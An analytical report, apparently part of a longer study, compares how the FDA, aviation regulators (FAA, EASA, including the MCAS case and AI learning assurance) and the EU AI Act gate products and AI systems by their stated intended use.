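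The FDA gives subtler examples for devices. A company might size a stent, a small tube that holds open a passage in the body, for a different use from the one it states. It might call a product "CardioCalm", which implies an effect on the heart. Or it might sell an ultrasound device as a massager even though ultrasonic waves do not physically massage tissue. Each of these facts can help show what use the company intended, though none necessarily settles the question.

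Some commenters worried that if design counts as evidence, companies will avoid products with several possible uses. The FDA answered that it had long treated design this way without holding back new technology, and gave the locked software function as an example. That answer is reasonable for a function with an obvious purpose. Design is much less informative when a product suits many purposes equally well, so the FDA has to rely on what the seller says and does.

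The FDA also rejected the objection that the rule punishes truthful speech. Courts have repeatedly allowed the government to use speech as evidence of intent, and other laws also depend on intent. For example, a glass pipe is illegal drug paraphernalia only if somebody intends it for use with drugs.

### What a company may know about off-label use

Off-label use means using an authorised medical product for a purpose its authorisation does not cover. Under the old version of the rule, a manufacturer that knew of such a use had to provide adequate labelling for it, according to LexBlog. A company that learned doctors were using its product off-label could therefore, in principle, have to write instructions for a use the FDA had never authorised.

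The FDA deleted that sentence in 2021 and added that a company does not intend an unapproved use "based solely on" its knowledge that health care providers prescribe or use the device that way. If the X-ray company learns from a support call that a hospital runs its software on children, the software does not gain a new intended use, and the company doesn't have to write labelling for children.

The word "solely" implies that a company's knowledge could count as evidence of intent when combined with other evidence. One commenter asked the FDA to delete the word for that reason, but the agency kept it because it wanted that meaning. If the X-ray company began sending sales staff to doctors who treat only children, the FDA could consider those visits together with what the company knew, even if the staff discussed only the authorised use. But if the company warned doctors about the risks of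 using the software on children, the FDA would not treat the warning as evidence of intent. This seems sensible, since a company that feared its warnings would be used against it would have a reason not to give them.

This protection applies only to products that are legally on the market for at least one medical use, and only to use by health care providers. It does not protect a company that sells an unauthorised product and claims not to intend any medical use.

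### Why doctors may go beyond the label

The authorisation limits what a company may market, but doctors are mostly free to use a device in other ways. The FDA generally does not interfere with a health care provider's judgement in using a legally marketed product on an individual patient, and Congress has made this position law for devices. FDA Law Blog argues that the medical profession must play a significant part in deciding how devices are used. A doctor may have a patient whom no indication covers, and waiting for a company to file a new submission would not help that patient. Regulations also exempt some devices from 510(k) review, such as one made for a single patient named in a doctor's order and not offered for general sale.

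The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reported in 2015 that one in five prescriptions was for an off-label use (cited in Gonzalez and Agostinelli, 2022). That figure covers drugs and may be a poor guide to AI devices. A drug acts on the whole body, so a doctor can try it against a different disease, but software that reports only collapsed lungs cannot be used to find a broken rib. Users can more easily stray from the label by running the software on children, using images from an untested machine, or leaving an X-ray unread because the software did not flag it. A busy department would probably find the last of these most tempting, and it would make the software a substitute for the radiologist rather than an aid.

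If the FDA expects a harmful off-label use during a 510(k) review, it can require a statement about that use in the labelling, even though the company has not proposed it. The responsible director must first find that people are reasonably likely to use the device that way and that doing so could cause harm. For example, the FDA could decide that hospitals will probably run the X-ray software on children and that the software might miss collapsed lungs in them. It could then require a warning that nobody has tested the software on children.

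The FDA cannot hold up a 510(k) review over concerns about off-label use, however. It instructed its staff to complete the review before addressing them, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Complete 510(k) Review Before Addressing Off-Label Use Concerns*. A warning also leaves the decision to the doctor, who may ignore the warning or never read it. The FDA therefore has far more control over what the company sells than over how hospitals use the device.

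### Decision support software that needs no approval

Congress exempted some software from FDA device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. One exemption covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps health care professionals choose how to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. To qualify, the software must meet all four criteria in the table. The FDA published its interpretation of the criteria in 2022, issued a looser one on 6 January 2026, and replaced that with another edition on 29 January.

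| What the law requires | What the FDA changed in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from monitoring equipment | Separate readings, such as blood pressure taken at different visits, generally do not make a pattern |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | The information need not be something that doctors commonly discuss, if accepted sources support its relevance |
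| It supports professionals or gives them recommendations | Software that gives only one recommendation still fails, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Professionals can review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software | A summary of the general method may be enough; software for urgent decisions fails here |

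The third change matters most. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single answer or calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease. Under the new policy, the FDA will not regulate a program that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, or one that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But it will still regulate the second program if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, because a doctor would have little time to check the reasoning, or if it uses genetic data whose relevance is not established.

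Lawyers disagree about whether software that gives a single recommendation is still a medical device under the FDA's policy. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes it as potentially outside the device definition. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) argue that it is still a device, but one the FDA has chosen not to regulate. The FDA's wording supports their reading. The difference may matter little to companies today, but if they are right, the FDA could start regulating this software without waiting for Congress to change the law.

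The policy also leaves companies unsure what will be regulated. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA allows predictions of "future" heart trouble and regulates those for the next 24 hours, but does not indicate where the line falls between them. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that the FDA does not explain how it will judge that only one option is clinically appropriate. This gap is serious because doctors often disagree about treatment, and the company that wants to avoid review will be the first to make that judgment.

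Another dispute concerns automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. The FDA cites it as a reason to be strict about urgent decisions and highly automated software. Cooley objects that the agency's only cited support is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute, published before smartphones were common. The objection weakens the FDA's evidence but doesn't show that doctors are immune to the bias, and doctors have less chance to check a recommendation when they must act quickly.

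The exemption does not cover the company's X-ray software, which analyses medical images and so fails the first criterion. The FDA will not enforce the device rules against a program that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a report with a proposed diagnosis for her to review. If the program also examines the image, it needs authorisation. The exemption is also limited to software for professionals, so a program that gives the same recommendation to patients is still a device, although other FDA policies may exempt it from enforcement.

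### What the gate does well and where it leaks

For a product like the X-ray software, gating by stated use has advantages over a list of banned uses. Reviewers know which disease, patients and kind of image the evidence must cover, and they can reject evidence about anything else. The company cannot quietly add a disease later, and the FDA is not bound by a misleading label.

Sandalow and colleagues report that some manufacturers have dropped promising tools because FDA authorisation was too expensive and complicated. Others design their products to avoid FDA regulation, for instance by making no medical claims or presenting them as wellness tools. Customers may not realise that the FDA has never reviewed these products.

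The FDA once warned WHOOP that its wristband for estimating blood pressure was a medical device, because blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. The agency reversed that position in its January 2026 guidance on wellness products. A non-invasive product may now estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose without review if its maker intends the readings solely for wellness and meets certain other conditions. The maker may not mention a disease or claim clinical accuracy. It may suggest that a user see a doctor about an unusual reading, but it may not call the reading abnormal.

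Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the clarity because large companies had long sold similar features, while smaller ones that asked the FDA for advice were told they needed approval. They also expect the muted notifications to confuse people, and question whether the agency put innovation ahead of patient safety. Both reactions seem fair. A rule based on a maker's claims works best when customers read those claims and act on them, but the wristband takes the same measurement whatever its maker calls it, and a user with high blood pressure may rely on the number either way.

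The FDA has made less progress on monitoring devices after they are sold. It generally evaluates a device once, but an AI system's accuracy can fall as hospitals buy new machines or treat different patients. Manufacturers must watch for such problems and correct them, but in September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure AI devices' performance in actual use. By then it had about 2,500 fewer staff than in 2023, a drop of nearly 15%. It has considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from 510(k) review, which would make monitoring after sale more important. Congress has ordered the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers for this monitoring.

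## How aviation limits aircraft and AI functions to approved conditions

Aviation regulators control how an airline uses an aircraft as well as what a manufacturer may sell. They approve the aircraft's design, set the conditions in which anyone may fly it, and decide which airlines may use it for more demanding kinds of flight. A doctor may use a medical device off-label, but an airline may not load an aircraft beyond the weight limit in its manual, even if the captain thinks it would probably be safe.

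### Three permissions for one landing

Suppose an airline wants its crews to let the autopilot land the aircraft in fog so thick that the pilots see the runway only in the last seconds.

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the aviation authority's finding that a design meets the airworthiness standards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. The certificate covers only the design, so each aircraft also needs its own certificate of airworthiness. To include automatic landing in the design, the manufacturer has to show that the autopilot lands the aircraft in the right part of the runway across a range of winds and weights.

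The tested ranges then become operating limitations. The flight manual, which the authority approves along with the design, lists the maximum weight, the permitted speeds and altitudes, the minimum crew, and whether the aircraft may fly at night or into icing conditions. It also sets limits for automatic landing, such as a maximum crosswind. Under US law, pilots must follow the manual's limitations, but they may break them as far as an emergency requires.

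The airline must also hold an operator's certificate, and it needs further approval for certain kinds of flight. In the EU these include landing in low visibility, carrying dangerous goods and flying helicopters with night-vision equipment. To get approval for low-visibility landings, the airline must show that its crews have trained for them, that its mechanics maintain the autopilot to the required standard, and that its procedures cover a failure close to the ground.

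An airline must divert in fog if it isn't approved to land in those conditions, even if its aircraft is capable of doing so. An approved airline must also divert if the crosswind exceeds the limit in the manual. Regulators can enforce these detailed rules because they know every airline, can suspend its certificate, and can check flight recorders to see how a crew flew.

### The worse the failure, the stronger the proof

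Before certifying a large aircraft, the authority expects the manufacturer to list how each system could fail and to classify each failure by its worst likely effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly the manufacturer must check any software involved. The table combines EASA's guidance on system safety with DO-178C, the standard manufacturers generally follow for aircraft software.

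| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level and number of objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D, 26 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C, 62 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B, 69 |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A, 71 |

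The figure for catastrophic failures comes from a rough calculation in the guidance. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe causes happened about once per million flight hours. Failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures. Dividing the rate for system failures equally among them gives one per billion hours for each.

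Manufacturers calculate such a rate from the known reliability of parts and the number of parts that would have to fail together, because they cannot fly enough test hours to prove it. Being 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a billion per flight hour would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 750 years for a thousand aircraft each flying 4,000 hours a year. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

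Software has no comparable failure rate, because it doesn't wear out. It fails every time it meets a situation that its designers handled badly. Authorities therefore ask for evidence of how carefully the manufacturer built and checked it. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if software allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them, tests must show that it blocks reverse thrust when just one of those conditions is unmet. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but someone other than the developer must verify 30 of level A's objectives, compared with five of level C's.

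### Two engines over an ocean

Regulators sometimes widen a permission as evidence grows. In 1953, US regulators barred twin-engined airliners from routes that took them more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, based on flying time with one engine. Piston engines failed often enough to justify this. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and in 1985 the FAA began allowing 120 minutes for approved aircraft and airlines. It raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988. EASA approved the Airbus A350-900 for up to 370 minutes in 2014.

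American rules for these extended operations, known as ETOPS, depend partly on how often an engine type shuts down in flight across the world fleet. The limit is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for 120 minutes, 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 for anything longer. A manufacturer that relies on service experience needs at least 250,000 engine hours. Testing can also supply the evidence, and the Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with permission for 180 minutes.

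The shutdown rate matters so much because the risk of losing both engines rises with its square. Let *r* be the chance per hour that one engine shuts down, and *T* the longest diversion in hours. Either engine can fail first, at a rate of 2*r*, and the chance that the other fails before landing is about *rT*. The risk of losing both is therefore about 2*r*²*T* per flight hour. At the shutdown rate allowed for 120-minute diversions, this is 10 in a billion. At the rate allowed for 180-minute diversions, it is about 2.4 in a billion, roughly a quarter of the risk despite the longer diversion.

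This calculation holds only if the two failures are independent. In 1983, mechanics left oil seals out of all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet leaving Miami. All three engines eventually stopped, and the crew landed only because they restarted one. ETOPS rules therefore restrict doing the same maintenance on both engines of a twin-engine aircraft during one visit. Airlines must also keep monitoring their engine shutdown rates. An American airline that flies up to 180 minutes from an airport must carry out a full review if its rate over twelve months exceeds 0.03 per 1,000 engine hours.

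### Drones and the operation-based gate

The EU sorts drone flights into three categories, mainly by the risk of the operation, since full certification would make little sense for a two-kilogram camera drone.

In the open category, individual flights need no approval. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay in the pilot's sight and generally remain within 120 metres of the ground. It may not fly over crowds, carry dangerous goods or drop anything. Flights outside those limits normally fall into the specific category, where the operator assesses the risk and asks the national authority for authorisation. For a few standard scenarios, a declaration is enough. The certified category covers operations such as carrying passengers or flying large drones over crowds, and requires approvals much like those for crewed aircraft.

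A surveyor can photograph a field with a small drone without authorisation, but needs authorisation to fly the same drone along a power line beyond her sight. She has to classify each flight herself, which is easy because she can check weight, height and distance before take-off. Drone flights are harder for authorities to oversee than airlines, since anyone can buy a drone in a shop.

### Fitting machine learning into the system

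EASA wants to keep this approach for AI, with additional evidence for software that learns from data. It classes an AI function by its authority and by the harm a failure could do. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels of authority. At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At level 1, it assists a person. At level 2, it can decide or act while a person oversees it, and at level 3, it may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

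EASA thinks an AI tool used on the ground may need no qualification if staff fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output for safety without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

Engineers usually check software by tracing its code back to written requirements, such as the condition for reverse thrust. They cannot do this with a neural network, because nobody writes its rules and its millions of numerical weights have no individual requirements. EASA addresses this with learning assurance, a planned process for showing that the data, the training and the finished model are good enough for the job. EASA developed it in a March 2024 concept paper that covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2.

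The applicant begins with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, for what task and in what circumstances. The applicant then defines the operational domain, which is the set of conditions in which the whole system must work, and the operational design domain, which is the set for which the machine-learning component was designed. The operational design domain includes the range of each condition, how often different values occur and how the conditions depend on one another.

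The developer uses these definitions to collect data and sets some of it aside for testing. The developer then trains the model, checks it, converts it into the form that will run on the aircraft, and checks it again, because the conversion can change the model's behaviour. Finally, the developer shows that the complete system meets the original requirements.

Much therefore depends on how well the developer defines the two domains. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center argue in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to do this. They propose a standard table format for both domains. A table helps reviewers find missing limits, but it can't show them conditions the developer never thought of.

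### A runway detector with its domain written out

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing systems among the uses of machine learning in aircraft. A simple system for small aeroplanes could use a camera to film the view ahead, a neural network to find the runway in each image, and a display to outline it for the pilot. It would help the pilot line up on a visual approach in daylight. Because the pilot would make every decision, it would be a level 1 function.

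A hypothetical manufacturer might write the operational domain like this:

| Condition | Permitted range | How to check it in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Sun at least 5° above the horizon | Clock and position |
| Weather | Visibility of at least 5 km, no cloud between aircraft and runway | Weather report and the pilot's own view |
| Runway | Paved, 800 to 3,000 m long, free of snow | Runway database and airport reports |
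| Position | 300 m to 5 km from the runway, within 10° of its centreline | Satellite navigation |
| Attitude | Wings banked by no more than 15° | Motion sensors |

The manufacturer would have to add rules for combinations of conditions. A low sun may be harmless behind the aircraft but blinding straight ahead, so the limit of 5° might rise to 15° when the runway faces the sun. The concept of operations should also list what the system is not for, such as night landings or choosing between parallel runways. One question EASA suggests authorities ask applicants is "What should the system not be used for?"

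The neural network receives only pixels, not the weather report, so its design domain must describe the conditions as properties of the image, such as brightness, contrast, blur and the apparent size of the runway. A dirty lens can put the image outside this domain even on a clear day.

If the manufacturer divides each of the five conditions into five bands, the data has to cover 3,125 combinations, some of which will be rare. The manufacturer can fill gaps with simulated images if it shows that the network performs the same way on them as on real ones. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as requiring independence between data sets. For this product, a sensible approach would be to test on whole airports left out of the training data, because two frames from the same approach are almost copies of each other. Otherwise, a network that had memorised an airport could pass the test.

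At ten images a second, the network processes 36,000 images per hour of use, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean 3.6 errors an hour. If a misleading outline counts as a major failure, it may happen at most once in 100,000 hours. The manufacturer could display an outline only after ten consecutive images agree, which would make errors extremely rare if errors in each image were independent. But glare that causes an error in one image will probably cause errors in the next nine too, just as one maintenance mistake can stop several engines.

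### When the input leaves the domain

A conventional instrument often fails visibly, for example by going blank, but a neural network given an unfamiliar image usually still produces an answer. EASA therefore expects monitoring while the system is in use.

The simplest monitor is a range check. If the sun is too low or the aircraft is banked too steeply, the system removes the runway outline and shows the pilot the reason. A second monitor can compare each image statistically with the training data and reject those that differ too much. A third can compare the outline with the runway's position in the database. The third is probably the most useful because it doesn't depend on the camera. It would detect when the network had mistaken a nearby taxiway for the runway, an error human pilots also make.

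None of these checks covers every case. The camera might film a runway with fresh construction markings on a clear day, when every condition in the table is met. Statistical monitors also make mistakes. One that is too strict removes the display so often that pilots stop using it, while one that is too lax lets them see wrong outlines. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that an AI system at the limits of its design domain may stop answering or make up a solution without telling the user.

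Monitoring continues after approval. EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can use. Under the current proposal, a certified system may not keep learning during operation. The developer has to retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. This prevents the network from adapting to each airport during operation, but it means that the version in use has been tested.

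### The European proposals

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is a draft for public comment. EASA planned a three-month consultation but kept it open for four, until 10 March 2026, according to its list of consultations.

The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. It also implements the EU's AI Act in aviation. Council of the EU (2026) documents on the Digital Omnibus explain that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, without disturbing the existing certification system. Those requirements do not apply directly to certified aviation products, so an aircraft manufacturer would deal with its usual authority.

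The proposal covers level 1 and 2 systems that use supervised machine learning, which learns from labelled examples such as images with the runway marked, or unsupervised machine learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. It does not cover generative AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will later extend the framework to generative AI, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems based on written rules. EASA classes large language models as hybrid AI, meaning a mixture of approaches.

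EASA also intends to start by restricting how critical an AI system's function can be. The European Cockpit Association wants a stricter limit. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. EASA's Level 2, which includes automatic decisions under human oversight, seems to conflict with that. The pilots have a point that oversight can become nominal, and EASA itself accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. But aircraft already contain automatic functions that act faster than a pilot can, so a rule against any delegated authority would be hard to apply consistently.

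A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. The terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* list seventeen sets of rules to amend, from aircraft design and pilot licensing to drones and ground handling. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal or issued the second.

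Technical guidance is moving faster than the rules, and approvals may lag well behind. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a new draft of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and level 3 systems. EASA took comments on the draft until 12 August. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any level 2 system before 2035, or the most autonomous kind of level 3 system before 2050. These distant dates suggest how long EASA thinks it will take to prove such systems safe, but they are weak evidence about what AI will be able to do.

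### How MCAS outgrew its assessment

Boeing's 737 MAX had a type certificate and an approved manual, and licensed airlines flew it. Two of the aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators traced both crashes in large part to MCAS, a conventional flight-control program.

The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. In the original design, it acted only at high speed, when the wings met the airflow at a steep angle and the aircraft was under high g-forces, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees.

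In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the load condition, and raised the limit roughly fourfold, to 2.5 degrees. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and it could act again if the pilots corrected the movement but the sensor reading stayed high.

Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, two steps below catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated a faulty sensor, which would also have set off several other warnings. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.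 If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS depend on a single sensor.

The sensor on the Lion Air flight was off by 21 degrees, according to Indonesia's accident investigators. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea.

The FAA was poorly placed to catch the change. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities had concluded in 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical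 pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. It let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash, then grounded it for 20 months. The revised software compares two sensors, acts only once per event and cannot overpower the pilot's controls.

The safety standards would have required a safer design if Boeing had classified the failure correctly. The approval was based on an assessment of a weaker function than the one Boeing eventually installed. Boeing could also build on an earlier approval because the FAA certified the MAX as a modification of a 1960s design, much as the FDA compares a device with its predicate. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) includes new work on amending the rule for changed designs. Another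 new task would require already certified large aeroplanes to meet modern standards for crew warnings as far as possible.

### What the method assumes

An authority can judge a function this way only if the function has limits, because the severity classes depend on a list of the ways it might go wrong. The runway detector does one thing, so its manufacturer can list the ways it might mislead a pilot: no outline, a late outline, or an outline in the wrong place. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit assistant from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, has a much broader task, which Ryan describes as helping crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Kairós says that the pilot remains the decision-maker, which limits the system's authority but not the range of bad advice it could give. Listing every way that advice might be wrong would be much harder.

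The relevant conditions also have to be measurable in time to act on them, as height, crosswind and engine shutdowns are. "An unusual situation" is too vague to measure, and a system that accepts requests in ordinary language may have few conditions that anyone can express as a range. Even a measurable condition depends on an accurate sensor. MCAS responded as its software specified for a steep angle, but it was acting on a false sensor reading.

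Finally, a function needs a safe fallback for when its approved conditions no longer hold. A pilot who loses the runway outline can look out of the window or climb away and try again, and a twin-engined aircraft with one failed engine can divert to an airport that the crew chose before take-off. If nobody is on board to take over, as may be the case at level 3, the developer would have to build the fallback into the aircraft as another function, with its own domain and evidence.

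## When EU law treats a general-purpose system as intended for high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act starts from a system's written purpose when it attaches conditions to high-risk uses, much as an aviation authority relies on a manufacturer's written purpose when it examines a runway detector. Under the Act, however, the provider classifies its own system, and the authority supervising it may disagree. A company that sells an assistant for every kind of work has named no particular purpose, so the assistant's classification depends on how the law treats uses the company never mentioned.

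### The uses listed in Annex III

The Act classifies a system as high-risk in two ways. Annex I covers a system that is a regulated product, such as a toy or lift, or a safety component of one, if the product already needs an outside safety assessment. Annex III lists uses in eight areas and matters more for general-purpose assistants. The table gives one example from each area and a similar use that is not high-risk.

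| Area | A high-risk use | A similar use that is not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising emotions, where the Act does not ban it | Confirming that people are who they claim to be |
| Critical infrastructure | Keeping a water supply or road traffic safe | Protecting the same network against hackers only |
| Education | Grading university students | Grading exercises in a language app that leads to no accreditation |
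| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Scheduling their interviews |
| Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company from its business data alone |
| Law enforcement | Predicting who will become a victim of crime | Predicting where crime will happen |
| Migration | Helping to examine asylum applications | Verifying travel documents |
| Justice and elections | Helping a judge interpret the law | Planning the logistics of an election campaign |

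A general-purpose assistant could perform many of the tasks in both columns. But if its intended purpose includes anything in the middle column, the provider must meet all the high-risk duties. Besides those described earlier, Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists a quality management system, instructions for deployers, monitoring after sale and registration in a public EU database.

The provider has to classify the system before releasing it, when nobody has used it yet. Telling customers to have a person check the output doesn't take the system out of the high-risk category, because the European Commission, in its draft guidelines, treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. The exemptions for procedural and preparatory tasks also do little for an unrestricted assistant, since it can be used to profile people, and the Act never exempts profiling.

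### What paragraph 12 says

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft covers systems with many purposes. An authority would read everything the provider has written about the system, including instructions, contracts, usage policy, sales material and technical documentation. If these describe the system as "broadly applicable" without ruling out high-risk uses, or rule them out in some places but not others, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose. This applies "in particular" where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

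An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. Any limits must be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials".

A provider that says nothing about high-risk uses would therefore be treated as intending its system for them. The FDA can also consider more than a maker's label when determining intended use, but it looks for evidence of a particular medical use, whereas the Commission would infer a list of specific uses from one general claim.

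### One assistant with three sets of sales material

Suppose a company sells an office assistant that reads documents, compares them and answers questions. If a customer uploads a folder of CVs, the assistant can rank the applicants. In what follows, the software stays the same and only what the company writes about it changes.

At first, the company advertises "one assistant for every task in your business" on its website, and its terms forbid only illegal uses. This makes the assistant high-risk, because the ban doesn't exclude high-risk uses such as ranking applicants, which are legal once the requirements are met. The company would have to meet those requirements for hiring, grading exams, scoring borrowers and any other listed use that its presentation leaves open. An employer who ranks applicants with the assistant is using it as intended and has only a deployer's duties.

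The company's lawyers then add a clause to the terms that forbids customers to use the assistant to evaluate job applicants, students or borrowers. The marketing department keeps a case study about a retailer that cut 400 applications to a shortlist of ten, and a ready-made prompt called "Rank these CVs". The assistant is still high-risk because the company continues to promote it for evaluating job applicants. The exclusions for students and borrowers might still be valid, as nothing contradicts them, but it's unclear from the draft whether an authority can accept some exclusions and reject others.

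Finally, the company removes the case study and the prompt. It states in its terms, website, manual and sales presentations that the assistant is not for evaluating applicants or for any other use in Annex III, and it describes those uses in plain words. Its examples now show staff using the assistant to schedule interviews and look up the holiday policy. The assistant should no longer be high-risk, even though it can rank applicants just as well as before. Some customers will surely ignore the exclusion, but Wilson Sonsini reads the draft to mean that foreseeable misuse does not by itself become part of the intended purpose.

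The last version takes little effort to write, which is the main weakness of the rule. Paragraph 12 does not require a provider to block anything. It also does not mention usage data, so it is unclear how long the company could rely on its exclusion if its own records showed thousands of customers ranking applicants.

### When the customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, another company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that stays high-risk. The same applies if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk.

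The last rule applies only to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", so paragraph 12 largely determines who has to comply. If the assistant's maker sells it for everything, the assistant is already high-risk, and an employer who uses it to rank applicants hasn't changed its purpose. If the maker has consistently excluded hiring, the employer gives the assistant a new purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The employer must then produce the technical documentation, run the risk management system and carry out the conformity assessment.

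Few employers could do this for software they did not build. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to supply information and reasonable technical access. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the original provider out of the high-risk category therefore leaves the employer without the original provider's documentation.

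Most general-purpose providers will probably exclude high-risk uses, because otherwise they would have to prove their system fit for all of them. Their contracts would then prohibit uses that legislators wanted to allow under conditions. An employer that wants to rank applicants lawfully would have to buy a recruitment product whose maker has accepted the duties. That seems reasonable for hiring, where such products exist, but it may be less so for a small organisation with an unusual need that no specialist serves.

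It is also unclear how much a customer has to do to change a system's purpose. An employer might become a provider because one manager, against company policy, pasted five CVs into the assistant and asked who is best. Article 25 contains no obvious threshold that would prevent this, though the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article that may supply one.

### Whether the user sets the purpose

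Many companies would prefer a simpler reading, which DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes for general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Under this reading, the user defines the system's intended purpose "in the regulatory sense" by determining its specific use, and may take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

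This reading fits well with how assistants are used. An assistant's maker does not choose to rank anybody, and usually can't see when a customer does. Article 25 also names general-purpose systems, so legislators had them in mind when they wrote it.

The reading that users set a system's intended purpose fits the Act's definition poorly, because the Act defines that purpose as the use intended "by the provider", as specified in the provider's materials. If users set the purpose, Article 25 would have little reason to describe a customer as modifying it. An assistant would also have no purpose when the provider has to classify it.

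DLA Piper thinks the draft largely confirms that whoever directs a high-risk use bears the duties. But it says paragraph 12 effectively creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems, which may be hard to rebut for companies that advertise their assistants for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions. The presumption seems more important, because a company that has run such advertisements can't rely on its customers to carry the duties until it changes what it tells them.

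Companies can also use the same definition to argue against the Commission. It refers to a use "as specified" in the provider's materials, so a company that never mentioned asylum applications can say it didn't specify that use. The Commission could answer that a company specifies every use when it promises to help with everything. This answer is convincing if the company advertises help with "every task in your business", but less convincing if its manual merely describes a chat window.

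### What the consultation brought up

In *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), BSA, a trade association for business software companies, argues that paragraph 12 turns a test of intended purpose into a test of capability. BSA reasons that a general-purpose system can serve many purposes, so no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use, and nearly every such system would be classified as high-risk. It wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses.

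This overstates what the draft requires. Capability alone does not make a system high-risk under paragraph 12, because a provider can avoid that classification by consistently excluding high-risk uses. The sentence BSA objects to begins with "in particular" and seems to illustrate the rule rather than add a separate test. Even if the Commission deleted it, the presumption would remain.

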